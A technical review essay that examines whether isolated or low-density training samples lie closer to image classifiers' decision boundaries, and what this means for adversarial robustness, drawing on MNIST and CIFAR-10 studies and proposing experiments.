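Proximity to other classes cannot explain the margins of the MNIST noise images. Each was at a distance of at least 10 from the nearest sample with a different label, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would have given it a margin of at least 5. In the trained networks, the noise images had smaller margins than clean images, even though the clean images were much closer to other classes. An isolated training sample can therefore lie closer to the boundary than one with close neighbours.

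The reason is less clear. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that there is "little incentive" to increase the margins of such remote samples beyond a certain point, and acknowledge that their argument is weaker here than for wrong labels. The training loss offers one way to make the idea precise. Once the correct class scores 10 higher than the only other class, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.00005, so raising the score further hardly reduces it. The same is true of a clean image, but a clean 7 has thousands of similar sevens around it, and changes that help the network classify those sevens also tend to move the boundary away from this one. Few other samples have that effect on a noise image. The single isolated sample in the earlier logistic regression example stayed close to the boundary for the same reason.

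Theunissen and colleagues see support for their idea in the similar margins of the noise images, which could indicate a common maximum. A simpler explanation is that images of random noise with the same brightness and contrast are statistically alike. With 784 pixels, the distances between them vary by only a few per cent, so they could be expected to have similar margins whatever the cause.

A direct test would add several slightly altered copies of each noise image to the training set, all with the same label as the original. The copies would add to the original's influence on training but hardly change its distance to the opposite class. If the margins are small because widening them barely reduces the training loss, adding the copies should widen them. The test would need a control group with copies of clean images, because altered copies also directly train a network to ignore small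 changes.

### Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ

On CIFAR-10, noise images had margins as small as those of mislabelled images. Theunissen and colleagues attribute this to the noise images being less remote than those on MNIST. Replacing a photograph with noise increased its distance to the nearest opposite class much less than replacing a digit did. Contrast may partly explain this difference. A handwritten digit is a bright stroke on a dark background, so its noise version also has strong contrast. But a photograph of a plane in a hazy sky becomes faint noise on a nearly uniform grey, which may not be far from other pale photographs.

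This explanation is hard to reconcile with the one for MNIST. Noise images supposedly have small margins on MNIST because they are remote, but very small margins on CIFAR-10 because they are not remote enough. Both explanations could be true if closeness to other classes and a lack of similar samples each reduce the margin. But then remoteness alone would not predict whether a sample's margin is large or small, and an experiment would have to measure the two effects separately.

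CIFAR-10 margins were also smaller overall, although distances tend to be larger in a space with 3,072 dimensions than in one with 784. Theunissen and colleagues suspect that overlap between the classes reduces the margins. However, Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images with different labels are well separated in pixel space, so any overlap must be in what the images show, not in their pixel values. Discussing the weaker regression result for CIFAR-10, Mouton points out that Euclidean distance captures visual similarity better for centred grey digits than for colour photographs with backgrounds, so a photograph's nearest opposite-class neighbour may have little in common with it.

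The CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments also differed in more than their images. The CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional, the MNIST networks were fully connected, and the share of corrupted samples was 10% in one case and 20% in the other. Training both types of network on both datasets with the same share of corruption would show which differences come from the images.

### From noise to rare natural images

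The noise images in the experiment are isolated and also have unpredictable labels, so either property could be the cause of their small margins. Nothing in a noise image indicates its label, apart from a weak clue in its brightness and contrast, so a network can only fit it by memorising it. A photograph of an unusual boat may also be far from every other training image in pixel space, but it still has a hull and water around it. The network can recognise it from features it learned on other boats, and those boats may push the boundary away from it.

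*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measures how unpredictable a label is with a memorisation score. The score is the probability that a network classifies an example correctly when its training set includes that example, minus the probability when it doesn't. If 95% of networks trained with an image get it right, but 20% of those trained without it do, the image scores 0.75. An MNIST noise image should score about 0.9, because a network that hasn't seen it could do little better than guess among ten classes.

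Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared networks whose training data included a given example with those whose data did not. This took 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Training new networks for every left-out example would take millions of runs.

Memorised examples were common in CIFAR-100, where 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25, and in ImageNet, where about 32% scored at least 0.3, but MNIST had few. With a lower threshold of 0.15, *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) counts more than 40% of CIFAR-100 and more than half of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, as atypical.

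Feldman and Zhang found both atypical and mislabelled images among those with high memorisation scores, so a high score doesn't mean an example is isolated. A mislabelled image in the middle of a dense cluster has a high score, and an isolated image of a boat has a low one if the boat is easy to recognise.

Some of their results show that a single neighbour can affect how a network classifies an unseen image. They looked for pairs in which training on a memorised image raised the probability of correctly classifying a particular test image by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, covering 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. The two images usually looked very alike, and in the strongest cases they were near duplicates or came from the same set of photographs.

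After Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall test accuracy fell by only about 2.5 percentage points, and nearly all of that drop came from these 888 images. Removing a close neighbour with the right label often moved the boundary past the test image, so a network may place an unseen image from a rare group on the correct side only if the training set contains a similar one. This supports the idea that density matters for unseen inputs, but Feldman and Zhang chose the pairs because they showed this effect, and did not measure margins.

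*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) compared memorisation with an estimate of the margin. For each of 150 CIFAR-100 images, they computed a memorisation score by training a network without that image. They estimated the margin as the image's distance from an adversarial example, using an attack designed to find small changes. Feldman and Zhang's estimator had a correlation of 0.76 with the memorisation scores. Adversarial distance was much more weakly related to them, as was the distance of an image's internal representation from its class average, a rough measure of how unusual the image is.

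This is weak evidence that margin and memorisation are nearly unrelated. The memorisation scores were very noisy because only one network was trained without each image, and that noise lowers every correlation with them. Kozal and colleagues also tested the point in training after which the network always classified the image correctly. Like adversarial distance, it had a much weaker relationship with these scores than the estimator did, but its correlation with the estimator was 0.81. Adversarial distance might also have shown a stronger relationship with a less noisy score, but they do not report that comparison.

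### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies measures margin, density and labels for the same natural images. The missing experiment would regress the measured margin on all of them together:

$$\log m_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log r_k(x_i) + \beta_2\, q_i + \beta_3 \log D_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the input margin of image $x_i$, $r_k(x_i)$ is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, $q_i$ is its neighbourhood purity, $D_i$ is its nearest opposite-class distance, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained remainder. A negative $\beta_1$ would mean that isolated images lie closer to the boundary than crowded images with the same purity and opposite-class distance, and a positive $\beta_1$ would mean that they lie farther away. If $\beta_1$ is close to zero, density does not help predict the margin once purity and opposite-class distance are known.

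The regression should also be run with density alone, because density can affect the margin through the opposite-class distance $D_i$. Suppose every margin is a tenth of $D_i$, and $D_i$ is roughly proportional to $r_k$ because a fixed share of the labels is wrong everywhere. With density alone, $\beta_1$ would be about 1, so isolated images would lie farther from the boundary. With $D_i$ included, $\beta_1$ would be about 0. The first coefficient measures the total association with density, and the second measures what remains after accounting for nearby samples of other classes.

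A regression can separate these quantities only to a limited extent, because an isolated image has no close neighbours of any class, so its opposite-class distance cannot be small. The informative comparison is between isolated images and crowded images deep inside their own class, because both can be far from other classes. If a dataset has few such crowded images, the estimate of $\beta_1$ will depend heavily on the assumed shape of the relationship.

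The choice of space in which to measure density also matters. When Feldman and Zhang kept a trained network's representations fixed and retrained only the last layer on subsets of the data, 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, instead of 18,099. They conclude that the network had already placed its memorised images close to others of the same class. An image that is isolated in pixel space may therefore have many close neighbours in the last hidden layer of a network trained on it. Measuring density in pixel space, or in the representation of a separate network that has never seen the image, avoids this problem.

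Opposite-class distance could also be more informative if it were measured only along some directions. Mouton found that the shortest paths to the boundary lie mostly in directions in which images vary moderately or little, which together account for about 30% of the variance in the data. Mouton suggests that closeness to other samples in these directions may affect the margin more than ordinary Euclidean distance does.

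The analysis should control for the length of each input, since in some ReLU networks the margin grows in proportion to it. It should also separate rare but valid images from mislabelled ones. *APEX* (2026) cites earlier work showing that networks learn the two kinds differently, although both can have high memorisation scores. Feldman and Zhang published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the human labels that Paleka and Sanyal used for CIFAR-100 could help identify the mislabelled images.

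Researchers should fit separate regressions for training images and unseen images. Density could matter more for unseen images, because the boundary near them depends entirely on what the network learned from other images. Researchers should also report the results for unseen images with and without the misclassified ones. Test sets may lack the most isolated kinds of image. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), some memorised training examples are so rare that no test example belongs to the same group.

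Measuring margins for 10,000 images in each of ten networks, with nine rival classes, would take a manageable 900,000 searches, about a tenth of the number that Theunissen and colleagues ran for each dataset. For training images, the margins they already measured would be enough, since neighbour distances and purity take little computation. A sample of 10,000 could reveal weak effects. If density explained only 1% of the variance in margin, its estimated coefficient would be about ten times its standard error.

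Even a clear result would show only a correlation, because crowded and isolated images differ in many other ways. To test whether density itself affects the margin, one could delete the nearest same-class neighbours of some randomly chosen images, retrain the network, and measure the chosen images' margins again. This would change only the number of similar training images, not the chosen images' pixels or their distances to opposite-class images. Deleting an equal number of distant images in other runs would control for the effect of a smaller training set.

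## What density implies for adversarial robustness

An attacker who can change an input only up to a set limit can succeed only if that limit is at least as large as the input margin. The share of correctly classified inputs on which attacks succeed therefore estimates the share with margins below the limit, though a weak attack makes the estimate too low. Robust accuracy, a common measure, is the share of all test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Researchers can compare these shares between crowded and isolated inputs, or between whole datasets, without measuring individual margins.

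### Test images far from the training data

In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared how adversarially trained networks handle inputs at different distances from the training data. They measured a test image's distance as the average Euclidean distance between its activations in a late layer of a network and those of the five nearest training images. They then grouped the correctly classified test images by this distance and attacked them with changes no larger than those used in training.

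On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training data. The trend was similar when the activations came from an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 it hardly depended on whether the distance was measured using 5 neighbours or 1,000. It also appeared for German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Largest change allowed per pixel | Attacks that succeeded | Average distance from training data |
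|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 6.4% | 0.42 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 9.7% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 37.9% | 0.67 |

The averages in the table, which Zhang and colleagues rescaled to make the datasets comparable, are weaker evidence than the trend within each dataset. MNIST test images were slightly closer to their training data than Fashion-MNIST images were to theirs, yet more of the attacks on MNIST succeeded. But the attacker could change each MNIST pixel three times as much as each Fashion-MNIST pixel.

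Adversarial training offers a simple reason for the trend. Suppose it makes a network label everything within $\epsilon$ of a training image correctly. A test image of the same class at distance $s$ from that training image then has a margin of at least

$$\epsilon - s$$

With $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $s = 0.1$, the margin is guaranteed to be at least 0.2. If $s$ exceeds $\epsilon$, there is no guarantee. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee will rarely apply directly, because two photographs usually differ by far more than 0.031 in at least one pixel. Any robustness there must carry over from training images to test images that the network represents similarly, and it seems to carry over less well to images with distant neighbours.

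None of this settles how far isolated training samples lie from the decision boundary of an ordinary network. Adversarial training protects a ball around each training image, however few neighbours the image has, so only unseen images depend on the balls around others. An ordinary network has no such balls, and attacks of this size succeed on nearly all of its images, so success rates would hardly differ between crowded and isolated ones. The small margins that Theunissen and colleagues measured for noise images bear more directly on that distance.

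The difficulty of the images could also produce the trend. Schneider found that misclassified images have slightly more distant neighbours in a late layer. Zhang and colleagues left out misclassified images but kept those that the network classified correctly by a narrow lead, which may be both far from the training data and close to the boundary. They also did not record the neighbours' labels, so purity may explain part of the effect. Their distance measure also misses an important influence on robustness, since slight changes in the appearance of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images made the networks much easier to attack but barely changed accuracy or the distribution of distances from the training data.

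Other research concerns low density around the altered input rather than the original. According to *It Is All About Data*, Song and colleagues use a generative model to detect inputs in low-density regions and move them towards denser ones before classifying them. This defence assumes that attacks end in sparse regions. An attack that starts from an image in a dense cluster can still end in a sparse region, so the defence's success would not show that isolated images are easier to attack.

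### The peak density of a class

A class that is spread thinly over the input space cannot be safe from attack, whatever the classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove this for inputs with $n$ features between 0 and 1, which fill a cube. Let $U$ be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, and suppose the classifier gives at most half of the cube that class's label. A random sample of the class is then either misclassified or within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of an input with a different label, with probability at least

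$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

The exponent follows *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original theorem.

The proof starts from the fact that inputs with other labels fill at least half of the cube. A geometric inequality shows that the points farther than $\epsilon$ from a set this large have a total volume of at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}/(2\pi\epsilon)$. The safe samples of the class all lie in this region, where the density is at most $U$, so they make up at most a fraction $Ue^{-\pi\epsilon^2}/(2\pi\epsilon)$ of the class.

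If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, $U$ is 1, and with $\epsilon = 1$ at least 99.3% of its samples are vulnerable or already misclassified. A change of length 1 is small for images the size of those in CIFAR-10, where the cube's diagonal is 55. But if the class fills only a smaller cube with sides of 0.5, its density is $2^{3072}$, and the formula gives a positive probability only once $\epsilon$ reaches about 26, close to the smaller cube's diagonal of 27.7. High density makes the theorem uninformative because the whole class could fit into the safe volume.

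The second step of the proof also works for part of a class, so it can show that nearly all isolated samples are misclassified or close to the boundary. Suppose 10% of a class lies where the density is at most 1,000. With $\epsilon = 2$, the safe volume is at most $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$, so at most 0.028% of the class is both safe and in these sparse regions. At least 99.7% of the sparse samples are therefore misclassified or within 2 of the boundary, while samples in denser regions may be safe. These densities are far too low for photographs, though. If images occupy a tiny part of the cube, even the most isolated ones lie where the density is enormous by this measure.

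### Enlarged digits

High-resolution images are often easier to attack, possibly just because they have more dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels. This multiplies the distance between any two images by $b$, because each squared difference now occurs $b^2$ times. They prove that the best achievable robustness grows by the same factor, so a change just large enough to fool every classifier on the original digits must be $b$ times as large on the enlarged ones.

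One direction of the proof constructs a classifier for enlarged digits that averages each block and passes the result to a classifier for the original digits. Averaging makes any change to the image at least $b$ times shorter, so if the original classifier withstands changes of length $\epsilon$, the new one withstands changes of length $b\epsilon$.

Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. Each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 and then to 112 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool them became about twice as long. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the images grew, although the enlarged digits contained no new information. Their extra vulnerability therefore came from training, not from the data.

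Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST digits 56 pixels wide with CIFAR-10 photographs. Both datasets have ten classes and almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10). Networks were much easier to fool on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to density, since neighbouring pixels in MNIST are strongly correlated, so its classes should be packed into less volume.

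*It Is All About Data* lists this as evidence that denser classes lead to more robust networks, but the experiment did not measure density. The datasets also differ in other ways that could explain the result. Photographs are harder to classify than digits, and Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes were much closer together in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST.

### When a robust classifier can exist

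Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approach the problem from the other side and ask what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They assume that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, far enough from its edge that attacks stay inside. If some classifier makes errors on at most a share $\delta$ of the data under changes of length $\epsilon$, then at least one class must have a share of at least $1-\delta$ of its samples in a set with a volume of at most

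$$C e^{-n\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that class's label.

This is because only samples in the region's core, the points more than $\epsilon$ from its edge, are safe. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volume of a set to its volume after expansion, the core has at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$ times the volume of the region, which is less than $e^{-n\epsilon}$.

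Pal and colleagues call this property concentration, but in most of this literature "concentration" means that nearly all of a distribution lies close to any set containing half of it, which makes attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore call the property localisation.

The condition that the core have exponentially small volume is less demanding than it sounds. With 3,072 dimensions and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the core has at most $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of the region's volume, but shrinking a ball's radius by just 1% also leaves only about that fraction of its volume. Localisation is also not enough for robustness, because two classes could lie in the same tiny set, and then no classifier could be accurate.

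Pal and colleagues show that a stronger condition, which also requires the classes to be separated, is sufficient for a robust classifier to exist. Each class $k$ must have a set $S_k$ that contains at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of its samples, and at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its samples may lie within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then label everything within $\epsilon$ of $S_k$ as class $k$, because these expanded sets overlap only where there are few samples. Its error rate under changes of length $\epsilon$ is at most $\delta + \gamma$. For instance, if $\delta$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is 2%, there is a classifier that labels at least 97% of the data correctly under such changes, though the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

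One of their examples also shows that measuring density across classes can mislead. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, and distances are measured along its surface. The first class fills a small cap that extends a distance of 0.1 from a point $P$. Its density increases towards $P$ so that every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary along the edge of the cap classifies everything correctly, and 90% of the first class is more than 0.01 from it.

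Within the first class, samples in denser regions lie farther from the boundary. In 500 dimensions, the density halfway between $P$ and the edge is more than $10^{149}$ times the density at the edge. But the second class is even sparser, and its samples are typically 1.47 from the boundary because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere is about 90° from $P$. A researcher who studied only the first class would find that isolated samples lie close to the boundary, but would find them far from it after pooling the two classes.

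### How much space image classes take up

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are localised. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed) and food in 30 classes (Food-30), and images from ten generators that the network must tell apart (ResynthDB). For each class, they found the smallest box that contains its images and has sides along the directions in which those images vary most and least. The table converts the volumes they report into a typical side length (the geometric mean), on a scale where the full range of pixel values is a cube with sides of 1.

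| Dataset | One class, 32×32 pixels | One class, 96×96 pixels | All classes, 32×32 pixels | All classes, 96×96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Food-30 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

A box with 27,648 sides of typical length 0.05 has a volume close to zero, so the classes are strongly localised, and more so at higher resolution. The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues therefore gives no useful bound for these images. The estimates are rough because estimating the box requires more images than dimensions, so the researchers had to create at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. The boxes around whole datasets were also small and shrank at a similar rate, so most of the localisation is a property of images in general and does not show that the classes are separate.

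Localisation makes a robust classifier possible in principle, but the networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained did not become more robust as localisation increased. They report that attacks generally became easier at higher resolutions, for networks with and without defences. For an undefended classifier built on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the seed photographs fell from $1.74 \times 10^{-6}$ at 64×64 pixels to $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$ at 400×400.

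This comparison depends on how the change is measured. The larger images have 39 times as many pixel values, so the total length of the change rose, from about 0.15 to 0.29. If the larger images had only repeated pixels, as the enlarged digits did, the distances between images would have grown 6.25-fold, and equal robustness would have required the same rise in the length of the change. The input margins therefore grew with resolution, but by much less than this.

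Estimates of the best achievable robustness also suggest that the distribution of images allows larger margins than training produces. *It Is All About Data* describes work by Mahloujifar and colleagues and by Prescott and colleagues, who estimated from MNIST and CIFAR-10 samples how robust an imperfect classifier could be. Both groups' estimates were well above the robustness of the best networks at the time, though the gap for CIFAR-10 shrank when Zhang and Evans accounted for which images have uncertain labels.

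### Changing the distribution but not the task

If the distribution of inputs affects robustness, changing it should change robustness even when the task stays equally easy. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, first show this with two artificial problems, each of which has a perfect classifier. In both, the inputs are uniformly distributed over the cube $[0,1]^d$. The class depends on whether one feature exceeds 0.5 in the first problem, and on whether the sum of all $d$ features exceeds $d/2$ in the second.

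Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.1. In the first problem, only the 20% of inputs whose deciding feature is between 0.4 and 0.6 are vulnerable. In the second, with 3,072 features, the sum typically differs from $d/2$ by about 16, but the attacker can change it by 307, so at least 99% of inputs are vulnerable. The density is the same everywhere in both problems, so the difference in vulnerability comes entirely from how many features the boundary depends on.

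Ding and colleagues then altered real datasets. They smoothed MNIST digits, which gives them grey edges, and saturated CIFAR-10 photographs, which pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1. People can still recognise the images unless the changes are extreme. For each version of a dataset, they trained one network normally and another adversarially, and tested both on images altered the same way.

| Version of the dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
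|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest smoothing | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, strongly saturated (level 8) | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 80.3% | 79.7% |

Ordinary accuracy changed little except under extreme saturation, whereas robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled. Saturation also moves images farther from their neighbours, so the saturated photographs are less dense than the originals, yet the networks trained on them were more robust. Because the attack size stayed the same while the distances grew, this is not clear evidence that sparse data help. Doubling every pixel value would double all the distances, lower the density by a factor of $2^d$ and double the margins of a suitably rescaled network, without changing the problem. Density can be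 compared between datasets only relative to some other distance, such as the gap between classes.

That gap does not fully explain the results. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and rounded MNIST digits until the distance between classes was the same as in a smoothed version. Robust accuracy was 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original ones and 98.6% for the rounded ones. They also found that allowing changes beyond the valid pixel range made little difference, which ruled out the explanation that images at the edge of the cube are safer because an attacker has less room to change them.

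### More training data

Adding training samples makes data denser everywhere, and robustness needs more samples than ordinary accuracy does. *It Is All About Data* reports a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions. A constant number of samples is enough for an accurate linear classifier, but a robust one needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

An example with 10,000 features shows why robustness can require more training data than accuracy. Every feature is 1 for red samples and $-1$ for blue ones, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5. The classifier's weights are the average of the training samples, with the signs reversed for blue ones. With a single training sample, it classifies more than 99.9% of new samples correctly, because the errors in the weights mostly cancel out in the sum. An attacker can choose the direction in which to change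 each feature so that the errors add up. The average absolute weight is about 4.1, so changing every feature by 0.25 shifts the score by about 10,200. A typical score is 10,000, so about half the attacks succeed. With ten training samples, the average absolute weight falls to 1.5 and the shift to 3,800, and almost every attack fails.

The extra samples help here because they improve the weights, which increases the margins of nearly all inputs at once, not because any input gains a close neighbour. In high-dimensional data, even a large increase in density brings neighbours only slightly closer. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this difficulty that adversarial training cannot protect every valid image in a complex dataset, because no practical training set covers all the sparse regions.

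More training data improves robustness more on some real datasets than on others. Ding and colleagues trained networks adversarially on sets ranging from 1,000 images to the full training set. Robust test accuracy levelled off at about 27,000 images on MNIST but was still rising at the full size on CIFAR-10, which suggests that more data would help there.

Labelled photographs are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. *It Is All About Data* summarises their results. Uesato and colleagues and Carmon and colleagues used a trained classifier to label additional images, and found on CIFAR-10 and SVHN that these images could improve robustness at much lower cost. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy with artificial images from generative models, and attributed the improvement to the diversity of those images. Xing and colleagues recommend giving generated images less weight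 than real ones during training, to account for the quality of the generator.

These results are averages over test sets, so they don't show whether extra images help most in sparse regions. The emphasis on diversity is weak evidence that they do, because a generator that only produced near-copies of common images would add data to regions that were already dense. A direct test would measure each test image's distance from the training data before and after adding the extra images, then check whether margins grew more for test images that gained much closer neighbours than for the rest.

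In regions with mixed labels, removing data can be better than adding it. *It Is All About Data* describes a method for nearest-neighbour and similar classifiers that deletes the fewest training samples needed to leave all differently labelled samples a minimum distance apart. This makes the data sparser, but the boundary no longer has to fit into a narrow gap between the remaining samples.

### Giving some samples more weight

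Reweighting existing samples is another way to change their influence without collecting new ones. Robustness is harder to achieve in long-tailed datasets, where many classes have few samples. *It Is All About Data* describes methods by Wang and colleagues and by Qaraei and colleagues that give under-represented classes more weight in the training loss, somewhat as if the dataset contained several copies of each sample from those classes.

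Geometry-aware instance reweighting instead sets the weights by distance to the boundary. In general form, such a method minimises

$$\sum_i w(m_i) \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \ell(x_i + \delta,\, y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $m_i$ is an estimate of the input margin of training sample $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and the weight $w$ is larger for smaller margins. The idea is that a sample far from the boundary will stay correctly classified under attack anyway, so training should concentrate on those that might not.

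Whether weighting by margin favours crowded or isolated samples depends on how density relates to margin. If isolated training images have small margins, as the noise images did in ordinary networks, they would gain weight, which might make up for their lack of neighbours. But on MNIST, mislabelled images had the smallest margins. Weighting by margin alone would therefore give wrong labels the most influence, and fitting them more firmly could pull the boundary closer to the correctly labelled images around them.

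The margin estimate is another weak point, because it must be quick enough to update throughout training. Training could also make the attack that supplies the estimates fail without moving the boundary, for instance by flattening the network's scores near the training samples. Testing such a network with the same kind of attack would overstate its robustness, so any reported gain needs checking with a different attack or a direct search for boundary points.
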